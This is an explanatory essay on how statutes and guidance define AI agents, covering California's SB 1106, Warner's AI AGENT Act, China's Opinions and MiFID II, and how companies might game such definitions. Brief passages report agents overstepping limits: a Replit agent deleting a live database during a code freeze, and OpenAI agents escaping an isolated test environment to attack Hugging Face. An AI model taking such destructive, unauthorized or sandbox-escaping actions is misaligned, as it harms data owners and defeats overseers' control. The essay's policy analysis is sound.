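# How legal definitions of an AI agent decide what regulation covers and how it can be evaded

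## What a legal definition does and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code shell or a payment account. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that process refunds, rank job applicants, pay invoices and deploy software. A law on AI agents applies only to systems that fit its definition, so the wording determines who must keep records, run tests or appoint a supervisor. It also determines what a company would have to change, in the product or only in its paperwork, to escape those duties.

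Lawmakers have faced this drafting problem before, with trading software, unmanned aircraft and weapons that select targets on their own. Those fields have a longer record than AI agents do of how lawyers and engineers respond to a legal definition.

### The working parts of a definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides the scope of a law into what it regulates, whom, where and when. A statute usually sets the "what" through a sentence that applies the law to a named thing and a definition of that thing, and most of the problems arise in the definition.

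Colorado's 2024 AI statute illustrates how a definition determines what a law covers, though it isn't a guide to current law because by November 2025 lawmakers had delayed it and were renegotiating its terms. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* (2025), a survey of state bills, analyzes its wording. The statute covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about a consumer or are a substantial factor in making one. A substantial factor must be generated by an AI system, assist in making the decision, and be capable of altering the outcome. Because "and" joins these conditions, a system that misses any one of them falls outside that definition. The statute defines a consequential decision by listing eight fields, including employment, housing, insurance and lending, joined by "or", so each added field widens the law. It also excludes calculators, spreadsheets,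 spam filters and technology that performs narrow procedural tasks.

Small changes to any of these parts can change which products a law covers. For example, an agent might rank job applicants for a recruiter, who reads the ranking, interviews the top five and picks one. Colorado's wording covers this agent because the ranking can alter the outcome. A Maryland bill would have required the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision, so the recruiter could have argued that the interviews were the principal basis. Bills in Connecticut and Rhode Island excluded decisions that a human had some opportunity to oversee, which might have exempted the agent altogether.

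A drafter can make a definition broad by joining several complete definitions with "or". The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 gives five alternative descriptions of artificial intelligence, and a system or technique that fits any of them counts. One contributor to the handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) judges the result broad enough to capture nearly any intelligent system. State chatbot bills show how added conditions narrow a definition. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) ranks the bills from broad to narrow. The broadest cover any automated system that simulates conversation, which may include old customer-service menus that follow a script. Other bills add that the system must use AI. Still others require it both to generate content that was not fixed in advance and to accept open-ended input. The narrowest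 cover only chatbots with at least a million monthly users and other signs of risk.

The duties do not affect which systems meet the definition, but they determine who the definition matters to. They fall on roles that the law also defines. Colorado put duties on developers and on "deployers", the businesses that use a high-risk system. An early draft in Virginia would have added "integrators", such as a company that embeds someone else's résumé-scoring model in its own hiring software and sells the package. The drafters removed that role and its duties before the bill reached the governor. That change did not involve the definition of a high-risk system. Cavello and colleagues advise readers to treat such companion terms as external parts of the definition.

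### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and the price of precision

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not pose the risk the law targets, and under-inclusive when it misses things that do. The two faults often occur together. Schuett gives the example of defining AI as a system that achieves goals in the world. This definition covers a program that plays board games, which needs no regulation, but leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because such a car fails to achieve its goal.

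Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition, each drawn from EU or US law or from good drafting practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive, because under the principle of proportionality a law should go no further than its purpose needs. It should not be under-inclusive, because that makes the law ineffective. It should also be precise and understandable, which follows from the EU principle of legal certainty and from the American doctrine that a statute is void if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". As a matter of good practice, it should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. Schuett finds that existing definitions of "AI" fail on over-inclusion, under-inclusion and precision. Schuett admits that the scoring is subjective, but firmly concludes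 that lawmakers should stop using the term to set the scope of a law and should name the causes of the risk they have in mind.

No draft is likely to meet all six requirements. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, showed why in 1983 with the American rule that retires airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying when the risk they pose outweighs the cost of replacing them. Diver offers three drafts:

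1. No one may fly a commercial airplane after turning 60.
2. No one may fly a commercial airplane if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
3. No one may fly a commercial airplane if they fall into certain categories, which long tables set out by age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

The age limit is what lawyers call a bright line, a measurable limit that decides coverage without judgment. Everyone reads it the same way, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" draft seems to match the policy, but two officials may read it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a great deal of work to use. Diver calls the qualities at stake transparency (the words have one accepted meaning), congruence (the outcomes match the policy) and accessibility (people can apply the rule without undue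 effort). Adding exceptions does not fix the age limit. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" brings the vagueness back, and an exemption for anyone who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles tests the wrong thing.

Lawyers usually discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. The content of a rule, such as the age limit, is set before anyone acts, while a court or an agency supplies much of the content of a standard, such as "unreasonable risk", afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules take more work to write, that standards take more work to interpret and apply, and that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily work out what it requires of them. Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice between simple and complex law. Diver's tables show why that helps, because they are a rule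 and yet fit the policy well. The age limit fits badly because it is simple, and only indirectly because it is a rule.

Diver argues that the right degree of precision depends on the case. Clear-cut rules suit offences that are easy to conceal and areas with a large volume of disputes. Flexible or intricate wording is better where misclassification has serious consequences. Legislatures with many members tend toward open wording regardless, because it is easier to agree on. AI agents give reasons for both clear-cut and flexible wording. A company can conceal how much freedom it gives an agent, and a regulator would face a great many products, which both favor clear-cut rules. But the same agent may be harmless in one office and dangerous in another, which favors flexible wording.

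Diver expects a precise rule to discourage evasion, since violations are easy to see. But a company can change its software to fall outside the rule, sometimes by editing one line of a settings file, whereas a pilot cannot change a date of birth.

### How an AI agent works

At the centre of an agent is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The software around it does that, and engineers call this software the scaffold, or harness: the program that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and a loop in which to act. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine:

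1. The scaffold puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool request, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request in it. Control then goes back to the user.

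One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. This repetition gives an agent the features that Nannini and colleagues use to characterise it: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside the conversation, and adjusts its plan to the results.

A drafter who looks only at the model will misjudge what the system can do. This is the central criticism of official definitions in *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026). On the paper's account, a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a live database has a lot. Osmond and Jego also argue that autonomy doesn't come in levels but is a structural switch from a single pass through the model to a loop. That goes too far, because systems with a loop can still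 differ in how many steps wait for a person, and that difference can matter a good deal to the database's owner.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of things it can do given its tools and permissions, from its *autonomy*, its freedom to decide its own steps. An agent that reads public web pages without supervision has a small action-space and high autonomy. An agent that can delete a company's records but must ask permission each time has a large action-space and low autonomy. The framework describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, gives approval only at critical steps or failures, or only watches and perhaps audits afterwards.

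### Who controls which part

An AI system's provider is the party that develops or supplies it, and its deployer is the party that uses it. Nannini and colleagues point out that agents often involve three parties, because the company that supplies the model may not be the one that supplies the agent. The controls are spread among the three parties.

In Codex, control over the agent is divided among OpenAI's server, the program on the user's machine, and the user. The server writes the highest-priority message in the prompt and sets the order of the opening items. The program supplies the instructions and the list of tools. Through a configuration file, the user can replace the default instructions, add others, and point the program at a different server that uses the same protocol. The user can also connect outside tools. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, a restricted area with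 limits on file and network access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from elsewhere, which must enforce their own limits. A deployer who connects a payment tool therefore gives the agent a new power that the provider's sandbox does not restrict.

Approval settings are even easier to change. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, explains how to set the approval mode for one session or as the default for a machine, a project or a whole organisation. One mode skips permission prompts; Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, and administrators can disable it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions and found that experienced users shift toward automatic approval, although they also interrupt the agent more often when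 something looks wrong. A provider that can state how often an agent asks for permission when it ships may therefore have little idea a month later.

### Three ways to define an agent, and three ways to fail

Schuett proposes defining regulated systems by technique (how they were made), application (what they are for) or capability (what they can do). Technique helps little with agents, because the vast majority share one pattern, a language model that calls tools, so a clause describing that pattern would not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. That leaves application and capability. A definition can also be based on how much a system does without a person, which Schuett counts as a capability. The sample clauses below do not come from any statute.

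- **Function-based:** "Covered agent" means an AI system that a person uses, or supplies for use, to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.
- **Capability-based:** "Covered agent" means an AI system that can send money, alter a stored record or run code.
- **Autonomy-threshold:** "Covered agent" means an AI system that takes two or more actions in a row with no human approval between them.

Autonomy and capability have separate clauses because a user can change one without changing the other. When a user turns approvals on, the agent can still take all the same actions, but it no longer takes them alone. The clauses also require different information. The deployer knows what the agent is for, whoever connects the tools knows what it can do, and whoever sets the approval mode knows how often it asks for approval.

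Schuett rates clauses about applications as good at avoiding over-inclusion, because lawmakers often have a risk in one particular use in mind. Clauses about capabilities rate poorly, since a vending machine can move objects in the physical world just as an industrial robot can. Schuett ranks capabilities higher on flexibility, expecting clauses about them to stay current longer because new applications are bound to appear. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives some reason to doubt this. According to Cavello and colleagues, it set off a push to amend definitions that described what AI systems can do, while the definition in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill, is based on the decision rather than the technology and needed no update. This is one episode, and the amended definitions described AI in general, so a narrow clause about sending money might need less revision. Schuett prefers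 to combine elements, as in a law on facial recognition that is used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning.

A definition that fits when a legislature passes it can later stop fitting in three ways. *Gaming* means changing a product, its label or its paperwork to fall outside the definition while the risk stays the same. If a law exempts decisions that a human can oversee, a company might add a screen on which a clerk clicks "accept" under every ranking the agent produces, several hundred times a day. *Scope creep* is the spread of a definition to systems its drafters did not mean to regulate, and it can happen without bad faith. Cavello and colleagues found that drafters often copy definitions whole from one law to another and may leave out companion terms that limited the original. *Obsolescence* is the loss of fit as the technology changes, as happened to some definitions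 after ChatGPT. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, wording broad enough to cover a product redesigned to avoid the law is also broad enough to cover systems the drafters did not mean to regulate.

### Six test systems

Diver suggested measuring a rule's quality by giving hypothetical cases to the people who must apply it. The rule is transparent if their answers match one another, and congruent if the answers match what the rulemaker wanted. Six systems can serve as such cases for a definition of an AI agent.

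| System | What it can change outside the conversation | Who approves its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Nothing; it returns text | No actions to approve |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Almost nothing; it reads pages | No one |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Files, programs, anything its permissions reach | The user, every time |
| The same coding agent with approvals switched off | The same | No one |
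| Orchestrator whose sub-agents each do one step | Whatever its sub-agents can change between them | Depends on the set-up |
| Fixed script that reorders stock | Places orders and spends money | No one |

The chatbot without tools may give terrible advice, but a person has to carry it out. The chatbot with web search has a tool and a loop, so it fits many descriptions of an agent, though it does little that anyone would want to license. The two coding agents are the same product, with the same model, tools and permissions. Only the approval setting differs, so they are the best test of whether a definition depends on what a system can do or on what it does on its own.

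An orchestrator might book a business trip by having one sub-agent find the flight, another fill in the form and a third pay. IMDA describes this arrangement as a supervising agent that calls specialised agents as if they were tools. Each sub-agent does only one step, so a clause about "several steps" might not cover any of them individually, though together they complete the purchase. Official texts often use "agentic AI" as a synonym for AI agents, but some reserve it for several coordinated agents. Osmond and Jego think the number of agents is the wrong test, because the harm a system can do depends on its tools and permissions.

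The stock script orders 200 more boxes when fewer than 50 remain on the shelf. It contains no language model, but it spends a company's money day after day with no one watching. IMDA notes that software agents which follow fixed rules are not new. A legislature that wants to regulate AI agents almost certainly does not have this script in mind. But it is difficult to write a definition that excludes the script and still covers the unsupervised coding agent, because on a plain reading both act on the world without asking anyone.

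## How laws, bills and official guidance define an AI agent

### The electronic agent in contract law

Since 1999, American contract law has had a definition that covers a script ordering 200 boxes whenever the shelf runs low. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or another automated tool that is "used independently" to start an action, or to respond wholly or partly to electronic messages or performance, with no person reviewing the step or taking part in it.

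UETA's drafters needed the term because a contract normally requires two parties who agree. When one company's computer sends an order and another company's computer accepts it, perhaps nobody has agreed to that particular sale. The act lets the two programs form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. It does not make anyone register or test the programs, so a very broad definition did little harm. The same definition would do more harm in a law that required a licence for the programs it covered. In an official comment, the drafters anticipated software that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to read the definition accordingly.

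In its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only where a country enacts it, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) replaced the word "agent" with "automated system", meaning a computer system capable of carrying out actions without a person having to review them or step in. The change from UETA's "used" to "capable" matters for a coding agent that can run with approvals on or off. With approvals on, a person reviews every command, so the agent falls outside UETA's definition. It still meets UNCITRAL's definition because it could run without review.

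### California's SB 1106

In June 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon proposed what would have been the first definition of agentic AI in any US statute. His bill, SB 1106, began in February as a measure on data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. CalMatters' *SB 1106* (2026) shows that the measure would have required them to process deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 39–0 in May, under that title. Cabaldon replaced its contents on June 11, after it had reached the Assembly, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that senators supported any definition of an agent.

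The June text defined agentic AI as "stochastic" AI that is capable, alone or together with other agentic AI, of all of the following:

1. working toward multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them;
2. carrying out actions or tasks, running code externally, using outside tools, making purchases, or getting into accounts that need a login;
3. "egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or of its user.

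The text excluded a system that could respond only to direct prompts and had neither network egress (the ability to send traffic out of a network) nor shell access (access to the program through which a computer accepts typed commands).

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, offered its support if Cabaldon changed the definition. *SB 1106* (2026), the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the group's three objections, all of them good. CAIDP objected to "stochastic" because agents built in other ways can be just as dangerous, and because an enforcement agency would have to prove how stochastic a system is before any duty applied. A definition that relies on the word is also easy to evade. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those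 probabilities. An engineer can set the software to always pick the most likely word, and the company could then argue that chance plays no part in its product.

CAIDP also objected to the word "all", because an agent that runs tasks by itself and logs in to outside services would fall outside the definition if it did not also send data out of its network. The group added that details such as network egress were too narrow or would soon be out of date. In the committee's own example of harm, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze in 2025 and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. The egress condition might miss such a case, because an agent inside a network can delete a database without sending anything out of it.

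Slater Sharp, who prepared the committee's analysis, called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and argued that an umbrella term should be both. It should be simple because a business needs to know whether a law applies to it without studying how its software works. It should be broad because a legislature can easily narrow a broad term for one statute, for example by defining a "covered AI system", but would find it harder to widen a narrow term later. Sharp noted that California's general definition of AI took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of state law eighteen months later.

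That figure is a reason to get the wording right, but it doesn't settle how broad the wording should be. An overbroad definition reused 13 times will cover too much in all 13 places unless legislators narrow it each time. Sharp's advice is safest while the law attaches no duties to the term.

Both critics proposed replacement definitions. CAIDP changed the structure so that meeting any one of three descriptions would be enough, but its definition opens with AI that has "multiple coordinated AI agents". This excludes a single coding agent with approvals switched off, even though it can plan, run code and use tools on its own. CAIDP had criticized the June text for leaving out dangerous systems, but its own version leaves out one of the most common kinds. Sharp's sample wording covers AI composed of "one or more agents" that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously" break down tasks, adapt, and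 select, direct or execute actions. This includes single agents, but it defines agentic AI in terms of "agents" without saying what an agent is.

The committee adopted neither and took a rewrite from Cabaldon instead. The July text covers an AI system that can work toward abstract or multi-step goals by dividing or delegating them on its own and by adjusting its behavior to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". The system must also be able to act in the world, "including by" running code, using outside tools, buying things or opening accounts. The text drops the word "stochastic". The parts of the definition are still joined by "and", so a system must meet all of them. But the word "including" makes the listed actions examples, so an agent that deletes a database on its own network now qualifies.

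The rewrite kept an exclusion for a system that "only responds to direct prompts" and "lacks network egress or shell access". Applying it raises the kind of technical question Sharp thought businesses should not have to answer. The list of actions also ends with "or operating outside its own", with no noun after it. The missing words are presumably "network or shell", from the June draft. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces the July 2 version, which has the same gap in each of the three code sections that would have contained the definition.

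The bill's provisions on agentic AI would not have placed a duty on any private company. The bill would have added the term to a law on training data without otherwise changing that law. It would have required the Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI in its analysis of threats to infrastructure, and the Department of Technology to list the agentic systems that state agencies use. The existing list covers only "high-risk" automated decision systems, but the bill put no such limit on agents, so the list would probably have had to include a state programmer's coding assistant. The amendment also failed to update one line of the existing law, so agencies would have had to describe the personal data that their decision systems use, but not the data that their agents use.

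The privacy committee approved the bill 12–0 on July 1, with no opposition on file, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped it on August 13. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), a list of results for bills it had set aside because of their cost, marks SB 1106 "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. California does not carry bills from one two-year session into the next, so SB 1106 was dead by the time CalMatters was moving its tracker to the 2027–2028 session. The record does not show whether the definition affected the committee's decision.

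### Two bills in Congress

A June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, by U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would let people choose their own software to shop, post and manage accounts for them on large platforms, meaning those that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Its key term is "custodial user agent", a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorized to deal with such a platform for them, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate commerce committee.

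The draft's definition of a custodial user agent does not require artificial intelligence. A one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, describes AI agents as systems that make decisions with minimal oversight and may act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives", but the draft does not adopt that description. Its definition depends on the relationship between the software, the user and the platform, so a shopkeeper's fixed script that reorders stock through a large retail platform could qualify. A person who runs such an agent only for themselves is also a "provider" under the draft, and must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent uses the platform's special interface. That seems burdensome for the shopkeeper, though the FTC could let people register by vouching for themselves.

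The four adjectives describe how a well-behaved agent works, but they also decide which agents the law covers, so the bill may leave out badly behaved ones. Software that a user has authorized only vaguely, with nothing in writing, is not a custodial user agent, so the bill's duties of loyalty, care and data protection do not apply to it. Warner's bill also gives such software no right of access, which should encourage companies to meet the definition if their agents need the platform's interface. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. A company could build such an agent, get in through the ordinary login page and owe its customers none of the new duties, at least until the platform found a way to block it.

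It is similarly unclear whether the definition covers a platform's own assistant. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the draft as requiring Amazon to make sure that its assistant Alexa serves shoppers who choose to use it. The draft does contain a clause on agents that platforms provide, but the definition requires express authorization, and a platform might argue that an assistant it switched on by default was never expressly authorized.

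Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not specify when an agent's purchase binds its user. A court would still have to decide that under older law such as UETA, so two different definitions of an agent could apply to the same hotel booking.

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House in September 2026. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the bill followed two months of incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions. The largest was a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for finding every AI agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built it, monitoring it and cutting off its access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office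 of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents.

The announcement does not define an agent, although the definition would largely determine what an inventory includes. UETA's broad wording suits contract law, but here it would require a contractor to list every scheduled script on its servers. That list could run to thousands of entries, which would be hard to keep up to date and give a security team very little information. If only groups of coordinated agents counted, the contractor could leave out a single coding agent that has an administrator's password.

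### China, the OECD and Singapore

The Cyberspace Administration of China, with the state planning commission and the industry ministry, published a definition on May 8, 2026, in a document called the Implementation Opinions. It defines an agent as an intelligent system capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

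The Opinions do not appear to bind companies on their own. Most of their articles tell officials and industry to "explore", "encourage" or "promote" something, and there is no penalty clause. Xinhua, the state news agency, called them guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* mentions rules on AI agents among the developments of 2026, but does not include the Opinions in its list of administrative measures in force, which range from recommendation algorithms to AI companions. The Opinions do include plans for compulsory filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, but regulators would impose these under other laws. Firmer rules may already be on the way, since Zhao's *China's new AI rules* lists AI agents among three subjects on which China introduced new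 measures around July 2026.

The Opinions sort agents by sector and likely impact, so whether a doubtful case meets their definition would rarely matter much. An agent for medical diagnosis, for example, faces stricter treatment than one for office work. The Opinions also divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those an agent may make itself. The definition's wording would matter more if a later law copied it into a licensing scheme. Because the definition joins its five abilities with "and", a company might then argue that a program which forgets everything between sessions has no memory and is not an agent.

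The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compared academic definitions in a February 2026 paper, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and distinguished AI agents from agentic AI. AI agents "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with minimal supervision. These definitions work well enough as a common understanding, which is how the OECD offered them. In a law, "a degree of autonomy" would exclude almost nothing, since even a thermostat has some. If a law covered only agentic AI, a company could avoid it by replacing five small agents with one large one.

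Singapore's 2026 framework is voluntary and describes features that agents usually share, without setting a boundary. The chief feature is some independent planning and action over several steps toward a goal that the user sets. *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts this bottom-up approach with China's top-down list of 19 scenarios. Words such as "usually" and "some" are sensible in advice on managing risk, but in a law they would make it easier for a company to avoid a duty.

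### Six systems under four texts

The table applies four of these definitions to the six test systems. "Disputed" means that a competent lawyer could argue either side from the wording alone.

| System | UETA, "electronic agent" | SB 1106, June | SB 1106, July | AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
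| Coding agent that asks before each command | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| The same coding agent with approvals switched off | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Orchestrator whose sub-agents each do one step | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Fixed script that reorders stock | Yes | No | No | Disputed |

The chatbot without tools is a doubtful case under UETA because the answer depends on whether a person reviews its replies before they are used. The definition fits if a shop uses the chatbot to answer customers with no employee checking. It does not fit if someone uses the chatbot to draft a letter, because that person reviews the text.

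Whether either California draft covers the chatbot with web search depends on whether a few searches amount to breaking a goal into tasks. Looking up one fact does not, but comparing ten hotels and searching again after noticing that the first results had old prices arguably does. The chatbot also uses an outside tool and sends traffic out of its network, so it meets the June draft's other conditions and does not fit the July exclusion. Both drafts may therefore cover research tools that do not change anything.

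The June draft treats the two coding agents alike, because an agent can be "capable" of an action whatever its approval setting. Whether the definition covers them depends on network access. If a sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic, the agent arguably cannot "egress" anything and so falls outside the definition, even if it can delete every file in a project without asking. A regulator could reply that the agent leaves its shell, but it is unclear what leaving a shell would mean.

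The July draft covers the agent when approvals are off. When they are on, the draft is ambiguous. The agent waits for consent, which suggests that it is not covered, but the definition concerns what the system "can" do, and the same product can run without consent after one change in a menu. A company would favor the first reading and a regulator the second. If the company's reading won, every vendor could avoid the definition by shipping its agent with approvals on and letting customers turn them off.

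The orchestrator that books a trip is an electronic agent under UETA if it pays without review. If the traveller confirms the payment, lawyers could argue over whether the earlier unreviewed steps are enough to make it one. The June draft handles the arrangement best, because "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence" lets a regulator consider the programs together, even though the phrase uses the term it is meant to define. Cabaldon dropped those words in July. If one company sells the program that plans the trip, another the program that fills in forms and a third the program that pays, each can deny that its product is agentic because no single program both plans and acts. A regulator would then have to argue that the three products form one system.

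Under Warner's draft, the orchestrator qualifies if the traveller expressly authorized it and the booking site is large enough. An agent may pass its authority to another company's system only with the user's specific permission, and the recipient then takes on the same duties. The stock script qualifies on the same conditions, so the draft probably covers a script that orders through a large platform but not one that emails a local supplier.

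Several of these results depend on one or two words. If "any" replaced "all" in the June draft, a system would count as an agent by meeting the second condition alone, which includes "executing actions or tasks". A chatbot that summarises a letter executes a task, so only the exclusion would keep it outside the definition. CAIDP was right that "all" left out too many systems, but the conditions were too loosely written for "any" to work either.

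The word "autonomously" causes trouble because it can apply to different things. Sharp's sample wording, "autonomously or semi-autonomously", covers the coding agent in both settings. Without "or semi-autonomously", the version that asks permission could fall outside the definition. The Chinese definition is similarly uncertain in English. Geopolitechs translates part of it as "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making", where "autonomous" might describe only perception. The newsletter Sinocism's translation applies "autonomous" to all five listed capabilities, so an agent that waits for permission to act might not qualify.

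California's July exclusion uses the phrase "only responds", which seems to describe a simple chatbot but could also cover a coding agent. A coding agent does nothing until someone types a request, and then it may run hundreds of commands. It "only responds" if the whole chain of commands counts as the response, but not if only the first step does. The drafters limited this loophole by also requiring that the system lack "network egress or shell access". Most readers would take that to mean that it must lack both, but a company whose agent has a shell and no network connection would argue that lacking one is enough.

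### Osmond and Jego's survey of official definitions

Osmond and Jego reviewed eleven official and private frameworks in March 2026, found faults like these to be widespread, and judged none of the frameworks technically adequate. They sort the errors into four groups. As noted above, they object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree and to counting agents. They also show that official bodies disagree about how many agents are needed. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a coordinator of several agents, while New Zealand's guidance requires only one.

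Another group of terms describes human thinking. New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide", and a European Commission report has them making "judgment calls". Osmond and Jego reply that a language model predicts text, and they fear that regulators will examine its supposed judgment instead of the permissions a developer gave it. The fear is reasonable, but the vocabulary is less dangerous than they suggest. A court can apply Colorado's statute on AI systems that "make" consequential decisions without deciding whether machines think, because it only has to ask whether the output determined, for example, who got a loan.

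Their criticism of "learning" and "memory" is more useful to a drafter. New South Wales describes an agent as software that adapts continuously through learning, but most agents run on a model whose internal values stay fixed once it is in use. An agent's apparent memory is usually stored text that the scaffold puts back into the prompt. If a statute required an agent to learn, the maker of an ordinary agent could truthfully say that its model does not. If a statute required a new certificate whenever a system "evolved", a developer might be able to give the agent access to a new database without needing one.

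The survey is weaker as a measure of what lawmakers have done. One of the eleven frameworks is a press release from the Bank of Singapore and another is an academic working paper. Several of the official texts, including the EU AI Act, contain no definition of an agent, so Osmond and Jego criticize general definitions of AI for failing to do something their drafters had not attempted. For Singapore, they examined the 2020 framework, although the government had published one specifically for agents two months before the survey. The newer framework focuses on tools and permissions, which is largely what they recommend.

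They also propose a definition, assembled from the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It describes an "autonomous computational system" that works toward set goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". The system acts through tools, external systems "and other agents" with minimal human intervention, adapts to human feedback, and stays within instructions and guardrails.

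Osmond and Jego's own definition repeats most of the errors they identified. "Perceiving" and "planning" are human vocabulary, and "minimal" intervention is a matter of degree. A strict reader could take "and other agents" to require more than one agent, and "adapting" could cause the same confusion about learning. They also warn that some regulators leave a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents, but a few pages later they reject levels of autonomy as a fallacy. It may be impossible to describe an agent in a sentence without some of these words, which would make the eleven frameworks' errors more understandable.

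The closing condition is the most serious problem. If a system must operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails" to count as an agentic AI system, one that breaks out of them no longer meets the definition, and a law using that definition would stop applying when it was most needed. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts that OpenAI's agents broke out in this way in July 2026, when they escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The attack also counts against Osmond and Jego's claim that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its prompt, permissions and scaffold. A definition based on the permissions agents hold on paper would also have described these agents wrongly.

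## Algorithmic trading: defining software by the decisions it makes

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), adopted in 2014, defines automated decision-making by function. It covers trading software according to what the software decides about an order to buy or sell, whether or not it plans, learns or perceives. This definition avoids most of the words that cause trouble in laws on AI agents, and trading firms have had years to look for its weak points.

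### Which decisions count

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, process orders without determining any trading parameter, confirm orders, or handle trades after execution.

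"Limited" human intervention is open to dispute, so a second law defines it. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a system has limited or no human intervention if it makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. One automated decision is therefore enough, however much of the remaining work people do.

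Suppose a fund manager wants to buy 50,000 shares. A program alerts her that the price looks low, and she types in the order herself. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, confirms in a review of the rules that this isn't algorithmic trading (ESMA 2021). It also isn't algorithmic trading if she sets the price and quantity and a router only picks the exchange. But the definition does cover software that splits her order into 500 pieces and decides when to send each one.

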